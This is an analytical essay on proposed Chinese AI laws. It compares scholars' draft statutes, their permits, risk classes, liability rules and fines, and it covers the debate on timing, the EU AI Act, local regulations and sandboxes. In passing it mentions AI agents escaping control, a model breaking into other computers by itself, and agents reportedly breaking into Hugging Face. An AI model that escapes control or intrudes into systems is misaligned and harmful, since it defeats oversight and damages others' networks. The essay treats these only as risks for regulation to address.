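The public or the state must already have suffered harm in every case, so procurators couldn't sue a developer merely for releasing an untested model. They also couldn't use this law to make an agency carry out Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law. If regulators neglected to supervise AI safety, procurators would have to wait until the neglect led to harm in one of the listed fields.

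## What do the scholars' drafts of an AI law propose?

A comprehensive AI law could require precautions before anyone is harmed and set fines large enough to matter to a big company. The official projects are still in preparation, but Chinese academics have written complete drafts of such a law.

A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led by Zhou Hui, a scholar of internet law, published its Model Law in August 2023. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese digital policy, translated version 1.0 in full as the *Model Law* (2023). Version 2.0 was in circulation by 2024. In March of that year, Zhang Linghan, Yang Jianjun and colleagues (2024) proposed a law of 96 articles in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. Most of its seven drafters are law professors, and one works at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

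Zhejiang University launched the third draft on 24 September 2026. It has eight chapters and 99 articles, cut from 174 over five rounds of revision. Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026), an interview with the law professor Sun Xiaoxia, reports that the team visited more than 20 companies and consulted ministries. The interview covers the draft's risk classes in detail, but not its regulator, fines or treatment of open-source and general-purpose models.

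None of these texts has official standing, and past scholars' drafts have had mixed success. In DigiChina's *Forum: Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), Graham Webster recalls that academy scholars wrote a draft on personal information in 2005 at a government office's request. The project then stalled for years, and little of their text appears in the 2021 Personal Information Protection Law.

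| | Model Law 1.0 (2023) | Zhang Linghan's group (2024) | Zhejiang 1.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new National AI Office | Each ministry in its own field, under a coordinating mechanism | Not reported |
| Risk classes | On or off a "negative list" | Critical or ordinary | Levels of capability, reliability and impact, plus banned uses |
| Before release | Permit if listed; safety test for all | Risk assessment for all; licence only if another law requires it | Assessment of whether the system fits its task |
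| General-purpose models | Outside supervision and a yearly report | Alignment and regular safety assessments; the largest are critical | Not reported |
| Open source | Encouraged, but not exempt | Exempt if free | Not reported |
| Human control | Takeover at any time, for listed systems | Human supervision; in medicine, AI may only advise | Takeover counts towards reliability |
| Highest company fine | 50 million yuan or 4% of turnover | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover | Not reported |

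### The Model Law's permit

Under the Model Law, the state would keep a negative list of AI products and services. Anyone would need a permit from the National AI Office to develop or provide something on the list, while anything else would only require a filing. A ministry can't create a permit requirement through its own rules, so the scheme depends on a higher-ranking law.

The permit covers research and development as well as release. A company would have to apply before starting work on a listed system, even one meant only for its own engineers.

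The applicant must be a legal person established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. It needs specialists in safety and human supervision, an emergency plan, a safety assessment report and "safe and controllable" technical safeguards. The office has 45 days from accepting the application to decide, and can extend this by ten days. If a technical improvement, a new use or a new group of users later changes the risk, the company must apply again.

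Holders of a permit to provide AI must also ensure that people can intervene or take over at any time while their systems run by themselves. This is the draft's most concrete duty on human control. For unlisted AI, the draft has only the general principle in Article 4 that humans should always be able to supervise and control AI.

For unlisted services, the Model Law is looser than current practice in one respect. Providers would file within ten working days after launch, whereas officials now test public chatbots before they open. But every unlisted AI provider would have to file, not only those that can influence public opinion, and would have to audit its data, models and output at least every two years.

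Whether or not their models are on the list, foundation model developers must also set up a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders, publish a yearly social responsibility report and cut off customers who seriously break the law. The drafters don't specify what the outside supervisors may inspect or whether they could stop a training run.

The main weakness is that nobody knows what would be on the list. In the DigiChina forum, Jason Zhou of Concordia AI called the draft "hazy" on which capabilities count as high risk and on how the list would relate to ethics reviews. He thought the balance between innovation and safety would depend on the list's exact contents. Article 23 gives the office two criteria: how important the AI is to the economy and society, and how much damage would follow if someone attacked, tampered with or misused it. The second criterion fits a hacked power grid much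 better than an agent that escapes control on its own.

According to Zhou, the drafters said the list was meant to balance safety and development while keeping safety as the bottom line. This justifies having a list but doesn't explain why the draft leaves it blank. Article 73 addresses the omission better, because it would require the office to publish the list at least six months before the law took effect.

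Another problem is that the National AI Office would be responsible for both promoting the AI industry and regulating it, so it may hesitate to list the fastest-growing products.

### Critical AI in the 2024 draft

Zhang Linghan's group proposed no general permit. It placed heavier duties on "critical AI", which covers:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure;
- AI with a significant effect on people's life, freedom or dignity;
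- foundation models that reach "a certain level" of computing power, parameters and scale of use;
- other cases set by laws and administrative regulations.

Regulators would identify critical AI and notify the provider, who would have seven working days to register. Developers and providers of critical AI would need a safety department, a named person in charge, a risk assessment at least once a year and an emergency plan. They would also have to give users the means to supervise the system effectively. Regulators would carry out random tests and organise emergency drills.

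Every AI product, critical or not, needs a risk assessment before release, which the company may do itself. The assessment must cover bias, the effects on individuals and the public, safety risks, ethics review and whether the protective measures match the risk. Dangerous capabilities, such as hacking skill, could come under "safety risks", but the drafters don't mention them separately.

The third kind of critical AI is the most relevant to frontier models and the least precise. The draft gives no figure for "a certain level" and doesn't make clear whether a model must be large on all three measures. If it must, a very powerful model that a company keeps in-house could fail to count as critical AI because few people use it. The group also excluded "AI scientific research activities" from the law, and a company might claim that exemption for the same model.

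Article 77 goes further on severe risks than any binding Chinese rule. Developers of general AI would have to make it safe through "value alignment" and other techniques, assess it regularly and report the results to the regulator. The group defined general AI as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in several fields, so the article probably covers ordinary chatbots too. The article contains no method for checking alignment and no pass mark.

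Free and open-source AI would be exempt from the whole law. Read literally, this would let a developer avoid the alignment duty by giving its model away. The Supreme People's Court later adopted a narrower exemption, from liability only. On a state television programme, *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判"标尺"！* (2026), Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University defended the court's version, saying that such developers work for free and can't control what others do with their code. That is a good reason to limit their liability for other people's changes, but not to excuse them from testing before release, which they do control.

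The choice of regulators is also open to criticism. In *人工智能立法*, an article on what China can learn from the European Union (EU), Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024) list unclear regulators and rigid methods among five problems with Chinese legislation on AI. They want central and local authorities to work together, and controls that change with the setting. The 2024 draft meets the demand for flexible controls fairly well, since Article 61 requires regulators to adjust their classes as technology and uses develop. On cooperation between authorities, the draft leaves each ministry in charge of its own field. Ministries know their fields, but a company with a general-purpose product could have to deal with half a dozen of them.

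In *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026), Wang Yi of the academy's law institute objects that regulatory proposals in general are stuck trading off efficiency, safety and innovation. Wang would make trust the purpose of an AI law. Drafters of both earlier texts had already rejected a simple trade-off. In *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a joint discussion of whether an AI law is necessary and feasible, Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues described safety and development as a dialectical unity and wanted the law to give them equal weight. Neither formula helps much with a particular case, because a regulator who values trust, or both safety and development, still has to decide whether another month of testing is worth the delay.

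### Capability, reliability and task

Sun Xiaoxia, who heads Zhejiang University's institute for the digital rule of law, splits the Chinese word for intelligence, *zhineng*, into *neng*, the ability to do things, and *zhi*, the ability to judge. In *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an article published three months before the draft, he argues that much of the risk of AI comes from systems with a lot of *neng* and too little *zhi*. These systems act quickly and write fluently, so people overestimate their judgement. The amount of harm also depends on *shi*, the task people give them.

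The draft turns these ideas into three scales.

| Scale | Levels | What assessors consider |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (*neng*) | Auxiliary processing, limited automation, high automation, autonomous execution | Autonomy, reach of decisions, access to tools, continuous operation, power to change digital or physical surroundings |
| Reliability (*zhi*), which the draft calls "cognitive maturity" | Basic, general, higher, highly controlled | Accuracy, well-judged confidence, robustness, handling of unusual inputs, explanations, cybersecurity, human takeover, limits on behaviour, traceability |
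| Task (*shi*) | Low, general, high impact | Interests at stake, likelihood and severity of harm, number of people, duration, reversibility, vulnerability, remedies |

There are 48 combinations. An unreliable system might be acceptable for sorting holiday photos but not for approving bail. Some uses are banned even if their impact is low.

The drafters presume that a task has a high impact if it concerns life and health, personal freedom, dignity, equal opportunity, major property, education and employment, social security, the courts and administrative enforcement, or public safety. They presume the same of any task that could significantly affect many people. Presumptions can normally be rebutted, so a hospital might argue that a program that only books physiotherapy appointments has little effect on anyone's health. Sun doesn't explain what evidence would be enough to rebut one.

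The developer or user would assess a specific version of the system for a specific purpose and environment, and repeat the assessment when the system or task changed. Sun wants controls to cover all six stages of a system's life, from research to retirement. Under his proposal, a system that did badly could move to simpler work instead of being scrapped.

He defends this design partly by criticising the EU's AI Act, which he says classifies AI by field and by its consequences for fundamental rights. He thinks this can over-regulate immature systems and under-regulate very autonomous ones. The criticism is only partly fair, because the EU also imposes separate duties on general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most capable. But he is right that a label such as "medical" does not distinguish software that measures a tumour from software that starts chemotherapy. Li Shuguang, dean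 of law at Tianjin University, also wants regulators to judge risk by both setting and capability, and to require identities, authorisation, records and controls for agents, according to ScienceNet's *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题* (2026).

Sun also warns legislators against a "conjunction fallacy". Bias, unemployment, privacy leaks and superintelligence are much less likely to occur together than separately, so he thinks laws that assume all of them will be too defensive. He is right about the probability, but it has little bearing on legislation, because a law can cover several risks without assuming they will occur together.

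Measuring reliability is the more serious difficulty. Sun himself calls the standard for *zhi* vague and relative, and after the launch he said three matters still need detail: how to test cognitive maturity, how large a gap makes a system unfit, and how the result should affect liability. Without the first two, an assessor can complete the form but can't decide whether a system is fit.

He answers that some aspects of judgement are measurable, and suggests reasoning, explanation, the ability to apply knowledge in a new field, and the ability to recognise and correct one's own mistakes. Since nobody can look into a machine's mind, he would test its *zhi* through its observable *neng*. This is sensible as engineering, but it blurs the two scales he wanted to keep apart. The draft also blurs them by counting cybersecurity and humans' ability to take control towards cognitive maturity. A developer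 might then raise a system's grade by adding a better stop button, without improving its judgement.

The scheme would work best for products with a narrow purpose and is harder to apply to general-purpose models, which have no single task. A developer could grade one version of a chatbot for homework help and another for legal advice, but an unreleased model that its engineers use for everything has no obvious place on the task scale.

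Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) reports that scholars it interviewed think the draft responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. Whether the draft would help these companies depends on what counts as a new environment. If each hospital is one, a start-up with 300 hospital customers might need 300 assessments.

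The university released version 2.0 on 7 November, six weeks after the first. Yang Feng (2026), in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, reports that it adds detail on what agents may do for their users, their access to other companies' platforms, and liability. The questions behind the revision included whether telling an agent to pay someone authorises it to act as the user's legal representative, and whether the user must bear the loss when an agent orders the wrong takeaway.

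### Liability and fines

Both earlier drafts would relax the Supreme People's Court's rule that victims must normally prove fault. Under the Model Law, a developer or provider that has neglected its duties and harmed someone is liable unless it can prove it was not at fault. The 2024 draft makes the provider of an ordinary AI product liable if it failed to carry out its duties. It is stricter about critical AI, whose provider must prove it was not at fault even if the victim can't point to any particular breach.

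Zhang Linghan's group added several rules that the Model Law lacks. Users are liable for their own mistakes. A company that knows of a significant safety risk and does nothing may owe punitive damages in serious cases. A foundation model provider shares liability for its customers' illegal acts if it knew or should have known about them and failed to act, unless the model is open source.

Sun left some points open, including how the Zhejiang draft's assessments would affect liability. A finding that a system didn't fit its task would be strong evidence of fault. It is less clear whether a favourable finding should protect the company if the system then injures someone. In his article, Sun favoured strict liability, which doesn't require fault, in fields where lives are at risk.

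The fines in the two earlier drafts resemble those in the Personal Information Protection Law. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion yuan, a fine of 4% of turnover would be 800 million yuan, and a fine of 5% would be 1 billion. Regulators could also fine individuals up to 1 million yuan and, under the 2024 draft, ban them from management posts for a time. Both drafts provide lighter penalties for companies with effective compliance systems.

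The Model Law's penalties contain some mistakes. The main article on fines covers breaches of Articles 34 to 51, which leaves out the duty in Article 33 to test AI before release. The fine for working without a permit is at most 4% of the previous year's turnover, with no fixed sum as an alternative. A start-up with no revenue would therefore pay nothing, though the office could still order it to stop.

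### A hospital tool that orders treatment

Suppose a company sells hospitals a tool that checks chest scans for blood clots in the lungs and automatically orders a blood-thinning drug when it finds one. This could save a patient's life at night, when no specialist is on duty. But the drug could kill a patient who also has internal bleeding that the tool missed.

Under the Model Law, the company's duties depend on whether the National AI Office has put such tools on the negative list. If it has, the company needs a permit before it begins development. The finished tool may order the drug without a doctor's approval, as long as people can step in at any time. But the draft doesn't require anyone to be watching, so the doctor could be asleep and unable to step in. If the tool isn't on the list, the company tests it, launches it and files the details within ten working days, and the explicit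 duty to allow a takeover doesn't apply.

The draft from Zhang Linghan's group would not let the tool order treatment by itself. Because the tool affects people's lives, it would count as critical AI and need yearly assessments, an emergency plan and effective human supervision. Article 72 would also allow medical staff to use AI decisions only "as a reference", so the tool could recommend the drug, but a doctor would have to decide. This rule is clear and easy to enforce, but it would apply even if trials showed that the tool made fewer mistakes than tired doctors. It also wouldn't stop a doctor from approving every recommendation without checking it. If the tool were free and open source, the exemption in Article 95 might remove the rule altogether.

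The Zhejiang draft would first grade the tool on capability, impact and reliability. The tool orders drugs without approval, which probably puts it at the top level of capability, autonomous execution. Its task concerns life and health, so the drafters presume a high impact. The outcome then depends on the tool's reliability. Assessors would ask whether it recognises a blurred scan, whether it is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, and whether it works equally well at other hospitals and for other groups of patients.

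Sun used medical scans as an example. He said that AI can analyse large numbers of images quickly but has limited ability to reason about difficult cases, so leaving those entirely to the machine would be a mismatch. His approach might let this tool order the drug for obvious clots and refer unclear scans to a doctor. If it did worse than expected, the hospital could restrict it to flagging urgent scans. Updating the model or deciding to use it on children would require a new assessment. This is the most flexible of the three approaches, but until someone defines the levels of reliability, the company can't know in advance whether its tool is good enough.

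If the tool missed a bleed and the patient died, the family's case would also differ. Under the Model Law, the family would need to show that the company had neglected a duty, such as managing risks properly, and the company could still avoid liability by proving that it was not at fault. Under the 2024 draft, the company would have to prove from the start that it was not at fault, and the hospital would also be liable if it had let the tool act without a doctor's decision. Under the strict liability that Sun prefers, the company could not defend itself by showing that it had tested the tool carefully.

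## Should China pass a comprehensive AI law now?

Most of the scholars who have drafted an AI law want the legislature to pass one soon. The editors of Beihang University's social science journal called this the mainstream academic view in May 2024, when they published a joint discussion by Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and other scholars. In September 2026, Li Shuguang of Tianjin University called for a "basic AI law" without delay, ScienceNet reported. Scholars who favor waiting do not reject such a law, but they disagree with the others about what should come first. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Legal Daily in July 2026 that China should wait, but he expects a unified law at the end of the process.

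A law passed early does not have to be strict. In the Beihang discussion, Zhang Linghan quotes Premier Li Qiang's remark that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity, and wants a law that gives companies some room for error. In his June 2026 article, Sun Xiaoxia criticised calls for early, strict and all-round regulation as a product of "risk anxiety", but his team published a complete draft law three months later.

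### The case for acting soon

The first complaint is that the current rules overlap and leave gaps. Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology reported in the Beihang discussion that companies could not tell how the assessment of large models relates to ethics review. The problem has grown since then. A company that launches a popular companion chatbot may now need two filings, a separate safety assessment and two rounds of ethics review. If it keeps a more powerful model for its own engineers, only the ethics review clearly applies.

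Wang Yi blames this mixture of gaps and duplication on the lack of a common purpose. The limits of the agencies' powers are a simpler explanation. Han Xuzhi of East China University of Political Science and Law points out in the Beihang discussion that the CAC only has the power to regulate AI services, whereas surgical robots and self-driving cars are products. The CAC therefore can't cover them by drafting better rules.

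A comprehensive law would remove the duplication only if it merged the ministries' separate procedures. Cheng therefore wants the law to set up a single system of assessment and review. The State Council could also merge many of the procedures by administrative regulation, without waiting for the legislature.

Zhou Hui argues that the existing rules rank too low in the legal hierarchy, which limits both what they cover and how regulators can enforce them. This is plainly true of licences and fines. It has become less true of liability since the Supreme People's Court explained in September 2026 how the Civil Code applies to AI. But the court can only interpret existing law, so it could not, for example, make developers of medical AI software strictly liable.

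The argument from rank supports new statutory provisions, but they need not all be in one AI law. The legislature could set rules for training data in the Copyright Law and for AI products in the Product Quality Law, which the State Council already plans to amend. It could even add a duty to test dangerous models to the Cybersecurity Law, next to Article 20.

Supporters also argue that companies need certainty. Cheng says surveys found that small AI companies generally knew little about the rules. Treating them the same as large companies could give the large ones an advantage, so Cheng would simplify filing for small firms. A single statute would be easier to find than a dozen ministerial documents. But the certainty it gave would depend on its contents, and the scholars' drafts are vague on the points developers most need to know, such as which systems need a permit or when a model is large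 enough to count as critical.

The remaining argument is about influence abroad. Zhang Linghan (2024), in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (What Kind of AI Law Does China Need?), describes AI as a field in which countries compete over rules as well as technology. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei worry that China's rules stop at its borders, and want a law that also covers foreign activity affecting Chinese interests. They overstate the gap, because the Interim Measures on generative AI apply to any service offered to the public in mainland China and let the CAC act against services based abroad.

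China also doesn't necessarily need a comprehensive law to gain influence. Shen Wei and Chen Xu'anli (2025), in *人工智能国际法与国内法的双向互动*, an article on how international and domestic AI law affect each other, think it can do so by quickly making rules for particular uses. That seems plausible, because a foreign government could copy China's labelling rules without adopting the rest of its system. Influence is therefore the weakest of the arguments for acting soon.

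### The case for waiting

Zhi gave Legal Daily three reasons for starting with narrow rules. First, China has experience with "small, fast and flexible" lawmaking, and he thinks it has worked. Second, AI's uses vary widely, and separate rules can fit them more closely, while a law that tries to cover everything may end up as a list of empty principles. Third, court cases, local regulations and pilot programs can supply evidence for a later national law. Yao Xu of Fudan University recommends a similar method, "moving fast in small steps", in Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026).

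Zhi says the right time for a comprehensive law depends on three conditions:

- lawmakers understand the patterns by which AI develops;
- they know enough about how industry uses it to decide what to regulate and how strictly;
- they have a good grasp of the existing rules and of how regulators apply them.

He doesn't say how to tell when these conditions have been met. The last is probably close to being met, after more than four years of filings and enforcement. The second will be met in some industries long before others. The first is the most troublesome because it gets harder to meet as AI develops faster, so lawmakers who took it literally would wait longest when new dangers were appearing most quickly.

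However, legislators could base a law on a mistaken picture of the technology. In the Beihang discussion, Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue wrote in 2024 that the risks of generative AI were becoming stable and falling into recognisable types, and concluded that the focus had shifted to building a unified system of regulation. Two years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A detailed law based on the risks of 2024 might well have concentrated on chatbots.

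Whether China can wait to pass a comprehensive law depends partly on how well its narrow rules have kept up with new products. They kept up well with chatbots, as the Interim Measures took effect less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But Microsoft launched Xiaoice, a chatbot designed to be a friend, in China in 2014, and the rules for AI companions only took effect in July 2026. Regulators responded to the spread of AI agents within months, but with a policy that doesn't bind companies. China still has no dedicated rule for models that developers keep in-house.

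A ministry can act quickly, but it doesn't always. Chinese regulators may have acted faster on chatbots because chatbots could produce forbidden political content, and the regulators already had staff who routinely policed it. If so, narrow rules are less dependable against dangers outside the regulators' usual concerns.

Zhi told Legal Daily that China had already built the beginnings of a risk-control system with "full coverage". That is hard to reconcile with the lack of rules on internal models. He also lists gaps, including the circulation of data, intellectual property and the division of liability. He wants the state to fill these gaps over the next three to five years, and to raise filing and security assessment to a higher legal rank. The legislature would have to do much of this. Zhi's programme requires several pieces of legislation soon, so he is closer to those who want a comprehensive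 law now than his advice to wait suggests.

### What the EU's early law shows

The European Union (EU) passed its AI Act in 2024, and both sides of the debate in China cite it as evidence. Xu and Zhang Limei explain that the European Commission considered regulating sector by sector but chose a single law because separate rules in the EU's 27 member states could have divided its market, and because the EU legislates too slowly to write a new law for each use of AI. China is a single state that can issue sectoral rules quickly, so they think it has less need of a uniform law. Their argument will weaken if Chinese provinces and cities keep adding their own duties for AI companies.

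They mainly criticize the Act's risk classes as too rigid. A self-driving car might stay "high risk" even after the technology became much safer. They also fear that a strict reading of the ban on subliminal manipulation could catch ordinary shopping recommendations. That fear is far-fetched, because the ban applies only where significant harm occurs or is reasonably likely.

These objections stem from a fear that an AI law will be out of date as soon as it is passed. Chen Jidong (2026) raises this question in an article titled *Enactment, Then Obsolescence?* The EU's experience gives the fear some support. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating, so they had to add duties for general-purpose models before the Act took effect.

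In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. The new deadlines would be December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI built into products the EU already regulates. A major reason was that the technical standards weren't ready, so companies didn't know exactly how to comply.

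This is better evidence against creating duties before anyone can measure compliance than against legislating early. Chinese regulators made the same mistake on a smaller scale when they began requiring security assessments for generative AI about six months before TC260 published a method for them. A comprehensive law based on the Zhejiang draft could face a longer gap, because the drafters have not settled how to test a system's "cognitive maturity". The legislature could avoid this by having each duty take effect only after the relevant standard is ready.

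Xu and Zhang Limei expect the Act's high compliance costs to make companies invest elsewhere. The EU's delays don't show that this has happened, because the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems before they had begun, when nobody could have measured their effect. Xu and Zhang also argue that China, unlike the EU, lacks a large enough internal market to support strict regulation, which is doubtful for a country of 1.4 billion people. Their stronger argument is that China has more to lose from badly designed rules because its large AI industry is trying to catch up with America's.

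### A law about who decides

Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, suggested a different kind of law in the same Legal Daily interview. He wants legislators to concentrate on a two-part framework. The first part, a framework of issues, would guide or require everyone in the industry to take certain social values and interests seriously. The second, a framework of governance, would set out who has the power to decide each matter, who is responsible and what procedure they must follow.

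Suppose a developer has an unreleased model that is very good at breaking into computers. Under the first part, the law could require the developer to consider the danger to other people's networks. Under the second, it could name the agency that may order a test, set a deadline for the agency's decision and let the developer challenge that decision. The agency could set the amount of computing power that makes a model dangerous and change it later, so the law would not need to specify a figure.

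This would answer much of Chen's question, because the rules that become outdated fastest would be outside the statute. Zheng Zhifeng of Southwest University of Political Science and Law makes a similar case in the Beihang discussion. He notes that no code has ever contained all the rules its society needed. He would leave disputed subjects, such as property rights in data, to later laws. Xu and Zhang Limei also recommend a general law with more specific rules for each field.

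A framework can also require too little. Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law is unlikely to become outdated, but only because it demands so little, and a longer version of it would confirm Zhi's fear of empty principles. The second part of Dai's framework protects better against this, because legislators can define powers and deadlines exactly even when they can't predict the technology. But they would first have to decide whether a single office or each ministry should be in charge, and the scholars' drafts disagree on this.

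### Cities as testing grounds

While the national debate continues, local legislatures have been writing their own AI regulations. Shenzhen adopted a regulation on promoting the AI industry, the *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022), in August 2022, and Shanghai adopted its own version, the *上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例* (2022), in September. Both cities mainly wanted to build up their AI industries, but they also sorted AI by risk. They required assessment in advance for high-risk uses, and disclosure followed by later checks for the rest.

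In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) judged that both local AI laws and the Interim Measures offered the public little protection and mattered more as signals of official support for the industry.

A second wave of local legislation came in 2026. According to Outlook magazine's *AI立法地方探路* (2026), Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had begun formal deliberation by October, and Guangzhou was preparing for a third reading. These drafts are still mostly about promoting industry, but they contain more on safety and rights than the first wave did. Jiangsu's draft would let people affected by an algorithm's decision in fields such as healthcare, finance or justice demand an explanation they can understand. Hangzhou's would require providers to assess whether their algorithms are fair and explainable,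 and the city would try to stop employers from using AI as a pretext for dismissing staff.

Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, published its draft for comment in the summer of 2026. The local newspaper Meiri Shangbao reports in *首次将"开源开放"设为独立章节* (2026) that the draft is the first in China with a separate chapter on open source. The drafters also want to free providers of open-source data from some liability and moderately widen the "fair use" of copyrighted works as training data.

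A city has limited power to do such things. It can legislate only on the few subjects that the Legislation Law leaves to cities, and not on matters reserved to national statute, which include the basic civil system. Its province must also approve the regulation. Zhejiang's legislature took from October to December 2024 to approve Hangzhou's regulation on data trading, the *杭州市数据流通交易促进条例* (2024). That approval suggests that provinces interpret the list of subjects generously.

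| Hangzhou's idea | What the city could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Support open source | Fund developer communities and certify their licences | Free a developer from civil liability |
| Widen the use of training data | Release public data and help companies obtain licences | Create a new exception to copyright |
| Tolerate error | Excuse managers of public funds for investments that fail | Excuse a company from compensating a victim |
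| Allow trials of new technology | Provide sites and supervise the tests | Suspend national duties on filing or privacy |

The clause on training data is the most doubtful, because the Copyright Law allows new exceptions only through statutes or administrative regulations. A Hangzhou regulation therefore could not stop a publisher from suing a local developer. "Tolerance of error" is also narrower than it may sound, since in the drafts from Hangzhou, Nanjing and Xiamen it mainly concerns officials who invest public money in AI start-ups.

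Shenzhen has more freedom because it is a special economic zone. Its legislature may depart from national statutes within the zone as long as it respects their basic principles. In the Beihang discussion, Zhou Hui says that version 2.0 of his group's Model Law would similarly create special zones for AI, with more autonomy in governing it.

Local regulations would be useful trials if other legislators could learn from the results. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how pilot projects in self-driving cars and financial AI moved from local experiments to national standards. Outlook reports that Shenzhen's legislature checked how officials were carrying out the city's AI regulation and found that they sometimes announced new uses for AI without doing enough to put them into practice. The city later included the legislature's suggestions in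 its policies.

That is how a trial should work, but the lesson was about promoting AI. Outlook gives no comparable results on whether the risk classes in Shenzhen or Shanghai prevented harm. Wen Yuheng of China University of Political Science and Law sees the similarity of the new drafts as a sign of consensus that could help national legislators. The similarity could also mean that cities are copying national rules and one another, which would leave little to compare.

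Local officials and scholars told Outlook that some questions need national rules anyway, including who is liable when AI causes harm, who owns the rights to training data and AI output, and how to supervise services that cross provincial borders.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial of a new product on real users, with some of the usual rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator pioneered the idea in the mid-2010s. A company applies, and the regulator agrees to a limited number of users, a fixed period and certain safeguards. The company runs the trial and reports the results. The regulator may then let the company launch the product, require changes to it or stop it.

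Sandboxes are an attractive middle course because they let a product reach some users while regulators gather evidence for a general rule. Zhi, Cheng, and Xu and Zhang Limei all recommend them. Sun and Yusufu (2026), in *Global Legislative Developments in AI Governance*, do too, to keep law from falling behind technology. Xu Lei (2026), in *实验主义治理*, recommends a broader "experimentalist" approach, in which governments revise their rules as results come in. *论人工智能立法的基本路径* (2024), an article on the basic paths for AI legislation, prefers such experiments to sorting AI by risk, partly because risks are hard to assess and classify.

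Companies usually know about a product's faults before officials do, but may keep quiet for fear of punishment. Xu and Zhang Limei argue that immunity from administrative penalties would give them a reason to be open. The EU's AI Act protects a company in a sandbox from administrative fines if it follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, but the company must still compensate people it harms. Xu and Zhang Limei therefore go too far in suggesting that it escapes responsibility for the damage it causes.

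They also warn that companies could use what they know, and regulators don't, to steer regulators towards standards that suit the companies, so they would bring in outside auditors. Cheng would make sandboxes easier to enter and testing cheaper for small firms, which could otherwise find a sandbox too expensive.

For example, a Hangzhou start-up might want to test an agent that pays household bills for 500 elderly residents over six months. The draft regulations in Hangzhou and Nanjing provide for such limited trials. The city could limit the agent to 200 yuan per payment and require a person to check every unusual bill. But it couldn't exempt the company from the Personal Information Protection Law or from any filing that the CAC's rules require, and a resident who lost money could still sue.

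The CAC and the other ministries could relax their own rules for the trial, but even this middle course would need the legislature's help if it involved relaxing a statute. Under Article 16 of the Legislation Law, the NPC or its Standing Committee may suspend parts of a statute for a particular purpose, area and period. Alternatively, an AI law could give regulators a standing power to run sandboxes and could set the limits of that power.

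Sandboxes suit products whose possible harm grows with the number of users, such as the bill-paying agent, but are much less suitable for highly capable models. Limiting a trial to ten users would do little to contain a model that could break into other computers by itself, so the developer would have to test for that ability before the trial began.

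## Does this way of regulating AI meet the standards of the rule of law?

Chinese scholars disagree about when to pass an AI law but mostly agree that it should serve *fazhi*, the usual Chinese term for the rule of law. The word combines the characters for "law" and "govern", and can mean either that the government is subject to the law or that the government uses law to govern. The Constitution supports both readings. Article 5 commits China to governing the country according to law and requires every state organ and political party to obey the law. But Article 1, as amended in 2018, makes the Communist Party's leadership the defining feature of Chinese socialism, and no court can enforce Article 5 against the Party.

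### Three views of *fazhi*

According to official doctrine, Party leadership and the rule of law can't conflict, because the Party leads the people in making the law and then acts within it. An October 2014 decision of the Party's Central Committee called the Party's leadership the "most fundamental guarantee" of socialist rule of law. Xi Jinping said in 2015 that whether the Party or the law is greater is a false question, but that whether power or the law is greater is a real one for every official. Under this doctrine, the law therefore binds ministries and individual leaders, but there is no outside body that could hold the Party leadership to it.

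On this view, statutes turn policies that have already worked into lasting law, as Zou Xuegeng said of the 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law. The doctrine is less useful to a company when the policy changes but the published rules don't.

Chinese administrative lawyers generally accept the system and focus on narrower questions about who has which powers and what procedures they must follow. Wang Youhai (2023), in *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径*, a study of administrative filing, counts about 110 statutes and 270 administrative regulations that deal with filing. He complains that agencies demand too many filings, neglect supervision afterwards and run licensing schemes under the name of filing. He would keep filing but require a legal basis, a complete procedure and clear liability. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, an article on filing for generative AI algorithms, also recommends tighter legal control, and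 says companies should be told what they must correct.

Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences calls a sound legal framework a "safety valve" for AI, according to China Services Info's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*. He sees the law as a way to protect society from the technology. Wang Youhai also wants it to protect companies from the regulator.

Foreign and critical scholars often describe the system as rule by law, in which rulers use law as an instrument without being bound by it. In a passage headed "Policy Above the Law", Angela Huyue Zhang cites the political scientist Yuhua Wang, who argues that authoritarian rulers respect a "partial rule of law", with fair courts for business but not for politics. She also cites a saying among Chinese lawyers that "small cases are adjudicated by law, while major cases are decided by politics." The AI rulings so far fit this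 pattern quite well. The dispute over Ultraman pictures, for example, was a small case, and the Guangzhou court decided it with careful legal reasoning.

Other critics concentrate on the CAC. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University explains in an interview, Kuo's *In a League of Its Own* (2023), that the CAC runs the secretariat of a Party commission chaired by Xi, and that its authority from the Central Committee gives it more political weight than an ordinary ministry. Jamie Horsley, an American specialist in Chinese administrative law, goes further in DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), writing that merged Party-state bodies typically receive powers by statute "but are not subject to the law themselves".

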